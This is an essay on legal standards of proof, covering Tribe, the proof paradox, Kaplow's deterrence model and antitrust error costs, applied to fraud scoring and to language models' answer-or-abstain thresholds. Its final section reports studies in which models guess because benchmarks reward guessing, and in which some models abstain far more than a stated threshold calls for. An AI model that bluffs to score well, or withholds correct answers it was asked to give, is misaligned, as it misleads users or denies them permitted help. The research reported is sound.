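Most of the evidence runs against Tribe's fear that jurors would be overawed by such figures. In two experiments, Thompson and Schumann (1987) compared people's judgments with the results of Bayes' theorem and found that people generally gave statistical evidence too little weight. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, argued that keeping calculation out of trials leaves jurors relying on intuition, with all its biases. Tribe's objection to the calculation itself still holds, because a figure of 99.7% calculated without allowing for frame-ups is wrong however cautiously a jury treats it. But he acknowledged that it took arithmetic to show how wrong the figure was, and that a professional body with enough time and training might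 avoid the mistake.

Tribe also objected on moral grounds. A juror who puts her certainty of guilt at 95% and then convicts tells the accused that she would rather accept a one-in-twenty risk of punishing him wrongly than ask for better proof. Every legal system convicts some innocent people, but Tribe thought that tolerating such errors while each jury does its best was very different from instructing juries to aim for a 1% rate of wrongful convictions. He worried that citizens who heard juries announce these risks would become more willing to sacrifice others and less confident of their own safety.

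Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, doubts that openness matters this much morally. A jury that relies on an eyewitness also risks error, though it can't calculate the risk as precisely. Tribe would answer that jurors who feel certain don't intend to take any risk. But judges surveyed put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90% on average, so many of them apparently think the law permits conviction despite a noticeable doubt. If they are right, candour seems better than concealment, and Tribe himself wrote that it might have great value in a system that worked this way. A threshold is also a limit on error rather than a target. If a court with well-calibrated probabilities convicts only above 95%, fewer than 5% of its convictions will be wrong, and perhaps far fewer.

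Tribe's deepest concern was that a trial is both a search for the truth and a ritual through which a community settles conflicts and expresses respect for the person it accuses. Bayes' theorem needs a starting probability, and a juror who has to name one early in the trial must decide how much weight to give the fact that the state has charged the defendant. She might reasonably start at 60%. But if the charge rests on evidence that she will hear later, she will count that evidence twice. Tribe thought it was worse that she can't both estimate the probability of the defendant's guilt and suspend judgment until he has presented his case. The presumption of innocence is a commitment to treat him as innocent in the meantime, even if most defendants are guilty.

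Tribe's argument about measured doubt is persuasive for juries, but it depends on the setting. He confined it to criminal trials, and perhaps to serious ones, and he was more hopeful about using mathematics to design procedures than about using it in the jury room. Doctors use published numerical thresholds to decide whom to refer for cancer tests, and few patients would find that insulting, since a referral doesn't condemn them. Stating a threshold can also show respect, because an accused person who doesn't know how much doubt the decision-maker was prepared to disregard can't argue that it was too much.

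### The blue bus and the rodeo

Many people think that statistics alone can't justify a verdict, even when they are sound, correctly understood, and make the claim more probable than the standard of proof requires. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. In the blue bus example, a bus injures someone who can't identify it, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it runs 90% of the buses in the area. In philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organiser sues one of the spectators for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, so the claim against him is more likely than not to be true. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

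Chiao (2023) discusses a criminal version in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nothing shows which one refused. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 91% that people derive from Blackstone. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting all hundred causes 10 units of harm and acquitting them all causes 99. Under Kaplan's rule, the court should therefore convict all hundred, even though one of those convictions is certain to be wrong.

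The psychologist Gary Wells tested these intuitions in experiments published in 1992, which Tripp (2010) describes in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by a Mrs. Prob, whose dog had been killed by a bus. She was colour-blind, and only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. Some participants learned that 80% of the buses on the road were blue. Others heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away, who had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident and whose log was right 80% of the time. Both groups gave similar estimates, well over 50%, of the probability that a blue bus was responsible. But few of those who had only the traffic figures held the Blue Bus Company liable, while those who heard from the attendant were far more likely to.

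The attendant's entry makes a blue bus 80% likely only if blue and grey buses are equally common on the road, which that version didn't specify. But the participants rated the probabilities as equal, so this can't explain why their verdicts differed. Misunderstanding the civil standard may not explain it either. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) tested whether stating the standard as 51% would help, using a mock civil trial with 67 law students. This apparently didn't solve the problem, since the thesis concludes that probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

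Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, looked for the cause. They tested whether people prefer to rely on another human being by adding a version in which a computer program concluded that the Blue Bus Company was responsible. According to Tripp, participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. The best-supported explanation was that people hesitate when they can easily imagine the other company's bus hitting the dog, though this accounted for only part of the effect.

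### What bare statistics lack

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that statistical evidence of this kind lacks a causal connection to the event in dispute. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus went past, but the company's share of the traffic has no such connection to the accident. Chiao relays an objection based on the prison yard. If Jones took part, his own act helped to make it true that 99 prisoners attacked the guard, so the statistic is causally connected to his guilt. Wells's results raise another difficulty for the account as a description of how people think. In one version, an investigator took tyre prints from the dog and found that they matched eight of Blue Bus's ten vehicles and two of Grey Bus's ten. The bus that killed the dog left those prints, yet people were still reluctant to hold Blue Bus liable.

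David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed that good evidence is sensitive, meaning that we would probably not have believed the claim if it had been false. If Jones had stayed out of the attack, a witness would probably not have accused him, but we would still have thought him 99% likely to be guilty because nearly everyone else in the yard was. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, and they call caring about it for its own sake "knowledge fetishism". A prisoner who knows that a court will convict everyone in the yard has nothing to gain by holding back.

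Chiao replies that sensitivity concerns what would have happened in a single case, while a legal system should aim to be right across many. An unreliable witness's testimony may be sensitive and still lead to more wrong verdicts than a good statistic would. He accepts the logic of the incentive argument but doubts that the effect is always large, because most people don't know how courts treat evidence and many obey the law for moral reasons. Both points seem right, but judging evidence by its error rates, as Chiao does, also shows what is wrong with convicting in the prison yard case. A rule that convicts every prisoner there is right 99% of the time, yet its false positive rate is 100% because it doesn't distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

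The philosopher Martin Smith argues that statistical evidence lacks what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if we would need a special explanation should the claim turn out to be false despite the evidence. If a witness reported a blue bus and it was really grey, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. If blue buses make up 90% of the traffic and a grey one hit the victim, no special explanation is needed. The account captures the intuition well but has trouble with DNA evidence. When police find a suspect by searching a database, an innocent person's profile may match by chance, which needs no special explanation either, yet Chiao notes that courts accept such matches.

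Dale Nance, a scholar of evidence law, looks instead at the weight of evidence, meaning how complete it is. A plaintiff who offers only market share has probably not looked for timetables, drivers' records or dents. Tribe similarly would not let a plaintiff win on statistics alone unless she had a good reason for lacking other evidence. If she did, and the probability was high enough, he thought the only defensible verdict was for her, unless the company produced believable evidence of its own.

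This seems the most useful of the four accounts because it tells a decision-maker what to do next. But it doesn't fully explain the intuition, because many people would still refuse to convict Jones even after an exhaustive investigation had found no more evidence. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, suggests that a probability can account for missing evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false counts as only ten times as likely. Starting from even odds, the probability that the claim is true falls from 99% to 91%. But no rule fixes the power, and lowering the probability is a poor substitute for finding out what the missing evidence would have shown.

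Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, rejects the search for something that statistical evidence lacks and argues that statistics can be enough for liability or even a conviction. Courts are less hostile to statistics than the examples suggest. They use them in trademark disputes, to estimate how many consumers a product confuses, and in claims by large numbers of injured people who could not each afford to prove their case separately. Refusing statistical evidence can also be unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia offered statistics showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence than killers of Black victims. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because the statistics didn't show that anyone had discriminated against him in particular.

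### Comparing stories instead of measuring probability

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo deny that a verdict depends on the probability of a claim. According to their relative plausibility theory, judges and jurors compare the two sides' explanations by asking how coherent and simple each one is, how well it fits what they already know and how much of the evidence it covers. One side wins if its explanation is better than the other side's by as much as the standard of proof requires. Allen and Pardo object that the probabilities used in the rival account are "literally just made up by the decision maker".

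Their theory might also solve the conjunction problem. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If each is 70% likely and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Courts apply the standard to each element separately, so she wins even though her case as a whole is more likely false than true. The problem gets worse with more elements. If a charge has three independent elements, each proved to the 75% that McCullough's jurors may have had in mind, it is only 42% likely to be true. Comparing whole stories avoids the multiplication, which fewer than 10% of Irvine's respondents did anyway. Most averaged the strength of the elements.

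Lazic argues that the two camps are describing the same activity at different levels, a distinction he takes from the neuroscientist David Marr. One can say that a computer sorts a list of numbers, or one can specify the steps it uses, and an objection to those steps is not evidence against the general description. Similarly, relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability theory supplies a method for doing it. Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets certain consistency requirements must follow the rules of probability. Two explanations are then compared by taking the ratio of their probabilities, given the evidence.

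Lazic is right that jurors who reason about whole stories don't refute probability theory, which doesn't require them to weigh evidence one item at a time. His answer to the conjunction problem is less convincing. He multiplies the odds for the two elements, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That figure compares the 49% chance that both elements are true with the 9% chance that both are false. It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one is true, in which case the driver also owes nothing. In general, a story can be much more probable than its rival and still be improbable. If the prosecution's story has a probability of 40%, which is the figure Kaplan's rule requires, and the defence's has a probability of 10%, the odds are four to one, but the accused probably didn't do what the prosecution alleges.

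### Whether a model's score is evidence about the individual

A deployer can't follow the Nevada court's advice, because software that acts on a score needs a cut-off, and the code would contain that number even if nobody announced it. The number could still be too low, and people could still confuse, as in *Collins*, the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a matching person is innocent. Tribe's point about crowding out applies whenever an employee has to weigh a score of 0.97 against a customer's explanation. His moral objection applies to any numerical threshold for accusing or punishing someone, however good the model, but it is much weaker when the system only decides whether to answer a question or order a test.

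The proof paradox affects only some scores. Chiao traces much of the unease about algorithms in court to the intuition that showing something to be true of many people just like you is different from showing it to be true of you. All of a machine-learning model's outputs might seem open to this objection, since they come from patterns in other people's cases, and human judgment is open to it too because it also relies on generalisations. A judge who refuses bail because the accused has a drug problem and no steady job is reasoning from what such people tend to do, usually without having checked whether the generalisation is true. Chiao concludes that greater accuracy always counts in an algorithm's favour, though other values may outweigh it.

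It matters more whether the score depends on what the person did. Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims from customers of one repair garage, 90 of them fraudulent, and rejects any claim whose estimated probability of fraud is above 0.75. One model uses only the garage's identity and scores every claim at 0.90. Another uses each claim's photographs and invoices. It gives 0.99 to 80 of the claims, of which 79 are fraudulent, and 0.55 to the other 20, of which 11 are fraudulent.

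| | Garage only | Photographs and invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rejected | 100 | 80 |
| Honest claims rejected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | 0 | 11 |
| Harm, if rejecting an honest claim is three times as bad as paying a fraudulent one | 30 | 14 |

Both models are well calibrated, but the first relies only on a group statistic, as in the prison yard case, while the second provides evidence about individual claims and does less harm. A deployer can test for this difference by checking whether, among people who share background characteristics, the guilty score higher than the innocent. If they don't, the score is only a group statistic, however complicated the model. Employees may not notice the difference, since participants in the bus experiments trusted a computer program's conclusion as much as a witness's.

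If the insurer has only the first model, Kaplan's rule still requires it to reject all 100 claims, because paying them all would cause 90 units of harm. Tribe suggested a better use for such statistics in civil cases, which was to let a judge require the other side to produce its own evidence. The insurer could likewise ask these customers for photographs and invoices before deciding. Otherwise an honest customer of the garage would lose however carefully she documented her repairs, so she would have no reason to document them.

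## Louis Kaplow's proposal to set the burden of proof by its effects on behaviour

If an insurer rejects every claim from one garage, its honest customers may stop claiming at all. John Kaplan's rule doesn't account for such reactions because it takes the cases as given and covers only how to sort them. Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that this approach leaves out most of what a standard of proof does. By "burden of proof" he means the standard of proof.

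A lower standard of proof deters people from breaking the law, but it also discourages lawful conduct that a court might mistake for a violation, an effect called chilling. A firm may avoid a generous discount because it looks like an attempt to bankrupt a rival, and a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit. Kaplow would set the standard where the benefit of slightly more deterrence equals the harm from slightly more chilling.

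Courts' own errors are a poor guide to either effect. In *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), the antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker describes a city that punishes parking in front of a fire hydrant so harshly that nobody ever does it. He points out that its courts would make no mistakes, since they would have no cases, but even a doctor rushing to save a life wouldn't dare to stop there. Courts would also make no mistakes in a city that never enforced the ban.

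### What a change in the threshold does

In Kaplow's basic model, some people have an opportunity to commit a harmful act, and others a benign act that looks similar. The authorities scrutinise a fraction of these acts, and a tribunal imposes a fine if the evidence is stronger than a set threshold. Harmful acts tend to produce stronger evidence, but there is some overlap. People go ahead only if they would gain more than the expected sanction, which is the chance of scrutiny times the chance that the tribunal then finds them liable times the fine.

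Suppose the tribunal lowers its threshold slightly, raising the expected sanction from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for a benign one. For the harmful act, this deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110, because those with less to gain were already deterred and those with more will still act. If the act does 300 of harm, each person newly deterred saves society 300 minus a gain of about 105, or 195. The change also deters people who would gain between 10 and 12 from the benign act, and society loses about 11 for each of them without avoiding any harm.

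The remaining question is how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

*S*ₕ × *n*ₕ × (*h* − *g*ₕ) > *S*ᵦ × *n*ᵦ × *g*ᵦ

Here *S* is the increase in the expected sanction, *n* is the number of people at the margin for each unit of gain, *g* is what they would gain and *h* is the harm. The subscript h marks harmful acts and β benign ones. With the figures above, the left side is 10 × 195 × *n*ₕ = 1,950*n*ₕ and the right side is 2 × 11 × *n*ᵦ = 22*n*ᵦ. The lower threshold is therefore better unless there are at least about 89 times as many people at the margin of the benign act as at the margin of the harmful one.

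A court that asks whether guilt is more likely than not needs to know how many harmful and benign acts come before it and how often each kind produces evidence this strong. It doesn't need to know the harm, the gains or the number of people whose behaviour the threshold would change. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), which sets out the argument formally, finds that the court's calculation and the one for the best threshold share two factors and differ in seven others. If an act is very harmful, easy to deter and hard to confuse with anything lawful, the best threshold may be very low, but if it does little harm and closely resembles a great deal of useful activity, the best policy may be close to immunity.

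Kaplan's rule differs from both because it accounts for harms but treats behaviour as fixed. Kaplow accepts a similar method for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or allow a merger, where the main concern is what will happen after the decision.

### A worked example with invented figures

A city bans the dumping of toxic waste, which does $3,000 of harm per load. Two thousand hauliers could each dump one load. Of these, 1,000 would save $500 by doing so, 500 would save $750 and 500 would save $2,000. Another 10,000 hauliers could each carry a legal load that looks similar, 9,000 of them for a profit of $200 and 1,000 for a profit of $1,000. Inspectors check one load in ten, and the fine is $10,000.

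When inspectors check a dumper, they find strong evidence of dumping 40% of the time, moderate evidence 30% and weak evidence 10%. When they check a legal load, the figures are 3%, 7% and 20%. The city can choose how strong the evidence must be before it imposes a fine.

| | Weak or better | Moderate or better | Strong only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fine for dumping | $800 | $700 | $400 |
| Expected fine for a legal load | $300 | $100 | $30 |
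| Hauliers who dump | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hauliers who carry legal loads | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dumpers fined | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Honest hauliers fined | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Hauliers' total gains minus harm | $500,000 | $1,175,000 | −$1,325,000 |

The last row leaves out the fines because the city receives what the hauliers pay.

Raising the standard from weak to moderate evidence cuts the false positive rate from 30% to 10%, but ten times as many honest hauliers are now working, so more than three times as many are fined. Every honest haulier now working is still better off, because those who were already working face a smaller expected fine and the rest can now earn $200 at an expected cost of $100. The number of wrongful convictions can therefore rise while innocent people's prospects improve.

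Requiring moderate evidence gives the best total, but a court that had to find guilt more likely than not couldn't apply that rule. In the middle column, there is moderate evidence against 30 dumpers and 70 honest hauliers, so a haulier facing it is only 30% likely to be guilty. The court would have to require strong evidence, so another 1,000 hauliers would start dumping. Under the most lenient rule, there would be moderate evidence against 15 dumpers and only 7 honest hauliers, making guilt 68% likely. By this reasoning, Kaplow reaches the surprising result that demanding stronger evidence can make guilt less likely in the cases that only just meet the new standard.

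A stricter standard can also produce more false convictions where the police investigate only after a crime. Weaker deterrence leads to more crime, and so to more chances of convicting the wrong person, as Epps also warned. Kaplow shows that these outcomes are possible on plausible assumptions, but he doesn't measure how often they occur.

Many people would reject the best rule in the table because most of its fines fall on innocent hauliers, who in effect pay for a cleaner city. Kaplow sets aside how gains and losses should be distributed. This omission is easier to accept when the penalty is a fine that a business can treat as a running cost than when it is a prison sentence.

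### Allen and Stein's reply

Ronald Allen, who helped develop the relative plausibility theory, and Alex Stein, another law professor, replied a year later in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*. They objected that the information Kaplow's proposal requires would be "essentially, infinite[ly]" costly to obtain. The city in the example would need to know how many hauliers could save between $700 and $800 by dumping, but nobody records the dumping that people decided against.

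Kaplow anticipated this objection in his original article. He argued that setting a threshold at which guilt is more likely than not requires knowing how many guilty and innocent people will come before the court, which depends on the same hidden gains. His own method requires only one more fact, the size of the harm, which courts often estimate anyway when they award damages. He adds that flipping a coin would be even easier, so ease of use does not justify a rule that ignores what matters.

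This answers only part of the objection. A court can learn something about the mix of people who come before it under its present standard, but to change the standard it has to predict how people will react to a rule nobody has tried. Kaplow says that practical recommendations would need evidence that isn't readily available. His model is more useful for identifying what to investigate than for calculating a numerical standard.

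Allen and Stein also accuse Kaplow of neglecting the base rate. That would be a mistake if he were estimating whether a defendant is guilty, but he isn't. Their deeper disagreement is about what a trial is for. Allen and Stein want judges and jurors to seek the truth about the dispute in front of them by comparing the parties' stories. Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025) criticises this view but concedes that it has considerable academic support in the United States. For Kaplow, a verdict matters because of its consequences. Under his proposal, a haulier fined on moderate evidence could fairly complain that the city thought her probably innocent and fined her to influence other people. Her complaint would be even stronger if the penalty were a criminal record.

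Their remaining objection is that the law already shapes incentives in other ways. It defines liability by what people knew when they acted, and has separate rules for accidents, broken contracts and crimes, whereas Kaplow speaks only of harmful and benign acts. His own formal paper partly supports this objection. In it, he finds that raising the penalty and the standard of proof together is generally better, keeping deterrence constant while discouraging less lawful conduct.

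In the example, the city could require strong evidence and raise the fine to $17,500. The expected fine for dumping would be $700, the same as under the moderate rule, so 1,000 hauliers would still dump. But the city would fine only 30 honest hauliers instead of 100, along with 40 dumpers. A haulier facing strong evidence would then be 57% likely to be guilty, which satisfies the ordinary civil standard. The conflict between deterrence and accuracy arose partly because the fine was fixed, though a city can't raise fines beyond what people can pay.

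### How assumptions about cost decide antitrust cases

Antitrust lawyers, who deal with monopolies and cartels, have long argued about whether it is worse to condemn a good business practice or to permit a bad one. Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, held that condemning a good one does more lasting damage. Firms often discover what works before economists can explain it, while the rivals who lose out go to court at once. If a judge wrongly condemns the practice, the precedent deters every other firm from using it, and its benefits may be lost for good. If a judge wrongly permits a harmful practice, high prices eventually attract competitors and the harm fades, though Easterbrook acknowledged that this could take a long time.

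The argument has been very influential. Truth on the Market's *U.S. Antitrust Enforcement and Error Costs* (2015), which summarises an article by its author and Thom Lambert, contends that the Supreme Court has substantially adopted Easterbrook's approach.

Baker accepts decision theory as a neutral tool but thinks conservative antitrust scholars have applied it with false assumptions. He cites a study in which 81 international cartels lasted more than eight years on average, even though antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them. General Motors, IBM and Kodak dominated their markets for decades. Microsoft protected its dominance by shutting out rival technologies, so the competitors who were supposed to correct it couldn't get established.

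The cartel figures are only a partial reply to Easterbrook, who thought the rule against plain price-fixing was beneficial and worried mainly about practices whose effects are harder to judge. The examples of dominant firms are more relevant to that concern. Baker also denies that mistaken precedents outlast market power, but the history is mixed. The Supreme Court abandoned one antitrust rule after ten years, while its automatic ban on manufacturers setting shops' prices lasted from 1911 to 2007.

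The threshold under Kaplan's rule depends heavily on these durations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that either mistake costs $10 million a year. A wrongful condemnation that lasts 20 years then costs $200 million.

| Years before competition ends a wrongly permitted practice | Cost of wrongly permitting it | Cost ratio | Condemn when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | 10 : 1 | 0.91 |
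| 8 | $80 million | 2.5 : 1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | $200 million | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |

Changing only the estimate of how quickly competitors arrive lowers the threshold from roughly what judges say they require in criminal trials to the ordinary civil standard. The yearly harm is uncertain too. Carlton (2023) shows that the harm from an antitrust error depends on distortions already present in the market, such as taxes or existing market power. Anyone who defends a threshold by saying that one error is ten times worse than the other should therefore explain how long each kind of harm lasts and what might end it early.

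### When people know an AI system's threshold

Kaplow mentions that employers also set such thresholds, in their standards for promotion and discipline. The same reasoning applies to a deployer whose system judges conduct that people can change. Kaplan's rule may be enough for a medical test, because a tumour doesn't respond to the threshold, but it is only a starting point for decisions about insurance customers, who do respond.

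Suppose an insurer announces that it will reject any claim whose estimated probability of fraud is above 0.75. Some dishonest customers will stop making claims, but so may some honest ones who have lost their receipts. The insurer can count its wrongful rejections, at least those overturned on appeal, but it has no record of claims that customers never made. A fall in wrongful rejections could mean that the model has improved or that honest customers have stopped making claims. To find out which, the insurer could compare claim rates before and after the announcement and ask customers whether they had unreported losses.

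The announcement may also spoil the model's calibration. In the haulage example, moderate evidence meant a 68% chance of guilt under one rule and 30% under another because the rules changed who was working. An insurer that tests its model on claims made under an old threshold can't assume that a score of 0.75 will mean the same thing under a new one, so it needs to retest the model once customers have had time to react.

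People can also change how their conduct looks without changing the conduct itself. Kaplow's basic model leaves this out by assuming that each kind of act produces a fixed pattern of evidence. A fraudster who can see his score might edit an invoice until it drops to 0.74, and a student might reword an essay to get past an AI-writing detector. Honest customers who don't know the trick would then make up a larger share of the people the system flags. Deterrence would also suffer, because the threat of rejection discourages fraud only if honest claims are much less likely to be rejected. Baker makes the same point about firms, which have less reason to obey the law if courts often punish them even when they do.

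Keeping the threshold secret would make this kind of gaming harder, but customers would still react to rumours and their own experience, and they would find it harder to challenge a decision. Knowing that the threshold is 0.75 is of little use to a fraudster who can't see how the model scores his claim. An insurer could therefore publish the probability of fraud at which it rejects a claim, and what evidence a customer can offer in reply, without letting anyone submit trial claims to see how they score.

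## Language models told what a wrong answer costs

An insurer can tell its customers what threshold it uses. When a language model makes the decision, the deployer can also tell the model the threshold. The decision is then whether to answer a question or abstain with "I don't know". A false positive is a wrong answer, and a false negative is an abstention when the model would have answered correctly.

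Language models often state falsehoods confidently, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, first appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in April 2026.

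Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, and facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid such errors by abstaining when it is uncertain. But developers then refine and compare their models using tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

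### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

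This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

The courts' rule gives the same result. Following Tribe's advice, we measure the loss from each error by how much better the right decision would have scored. When the model's answer is wrong, abstaining would have scored *t*/(1 − *t*) points more, so *A*, the loss from a false positive, is *t*/(1 − *t*). When its answer is right, abstaining would have scored one point less, so *B*, the loss from a false negative, is 1. Kaplan's threshold, *A*/(*A* + *B*), is then *t*/(1 − *t*) divided by 1/(1 − *t*), which equals *t*.

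| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Where the same threshold appears in law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nowhere: the model should always guess |
| 0.50 | 1 | The ordinary civil standard |
| 0.75 | 3 | The Nevada judge's "seven and a half" |
| 0.90 | 9 | The average judge's figure for reasonable doubt |
| 0.91 | 10 | The figure people derive from Blackstone |

The 2025 text gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but it should be 3 (0.75/0.25). A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would raise its expected score by answering, despite an explicit instruction to answer only above 75%.

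Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in the tests that developers already compete on instead of creating more tests for hallucination. One model can then be best at every penalty level. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best for some purpose, and developers will argue about which purpose counts. The *Santosky* majority likewise wanted the standard of proof fixed in advance.

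In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Finding out whether models would act on a stated target required experiments.

### Models given a threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. All four models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the instructions asked them to reply with a single number, without reasoning first. In the first run the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice. DeepSeek's probabilities were much too high, so the researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale every model's probabilities to match how often its answers were right. Below, "measured confidence" means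 these rescaled probabilities.

In the second run the models could abstain. The instructions gave no threshold, but advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Right when it could abstain | Wrong when it could abstain | Abstained | Right answers lost for each wrong one avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 |
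| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 1.9 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 1.4 |

The last column compares the two runs. GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times as bad as withholding a right one. For DeepSeek, a wrong answer has to be nearly twice as bad. A deployer who tells a model to be cautious, without saying how cautious, accepts however many right answers that model withholds for each wrong one it avoids.

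The models used their confidence to decide whether to answer. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its measured confidence was about 77%, DeepSeek at about 74% and Gemma at only 38%. To test whether confidence affected the decision, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activity. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted that activity towards the pattern typical of low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted it the other way.

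In the last run, the researchers stated a threshold in the instructions and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The instructions told each model to estimate silently how likely it was to be right, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise abstain and ask an all-knowing model for advice. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed it exactly. A model that followed the threshold exactly and had a measured confidence of 80% would answer at every stated threshold below 80% and abstain at every one above.

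| | Stated threshold at which a model with 80% confidence abstains half the time | Rise in the stated threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | 80% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 109 points |

The last column is derived from the slopes of the curves the researchers fitted to the models' decisions. DeepSeek's tipping point is close to correct, so it is roughly right on average. But its individual decisions are unreliable, because they depend so weakly on the threshold that even moving the threshold across the whole scale would not take abstention from 20% to 80%. GPT-4o is too cautious and often abstains when its confidence is well above the stated threshold.

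Kumaran and colleagues also measured how much weight each model gave to its own confidence. A one-point rise in confidence should offset a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.05 points in DeepSeek, 0.66 in Gemma, 1.80 in GPT-4o and 1.49 in Qwen 80B. A ten-point rise in Qwen's confidence would therefore offset a rise of about 15 points in the threshold.

The most useful result for a deployer may be that raising the threshold improved accuracy only slightly. When GPT-4o answered rather than abstained, its accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points for every ten points added to the threshold. At that rate, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% would improve accuracy by four to five points.

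In some cases where a model seemed to disobey its instructions, it may have followed them but misjudged how likely its answer was to be right. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities behind a model's choice, but they instructed the model to judge its own answer. When they asked the models separately how sure they were, the replies matched measured confidence only loosely and were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though they still helped to predict when a model would abstain. Both problems lead to the same bad decisions for a deployer, but a model that misjudges its answers needs better estimates, while one that disobeys needs to follow instructions more reliably.

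The wording of the instructions also matters a great deal. Given the same instructions as GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The table therefore shows how Gemma behaves with favourable wording.

### Models given the payoffs

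The instructions can also state what each outcome is worth and leave the model to work out the threshold. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. A wrong answer is 1.4 points worse than abstaining and a right answer is 0.6 better, so the threshold is 1.4/(1.4 + 0.6), or 70%. The instructions also asked models to state their confidence and listed five principles, such as always telling the truth. The questions came from a collection called PopQA, and many were about obscure facts.

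| Model | Answered, with no special instructions | Share of answers wrong | Answered, with payoffs and principles | Share of answers wrong | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% | 15 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44% | 71% | 32% | 31 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% | 50 points |

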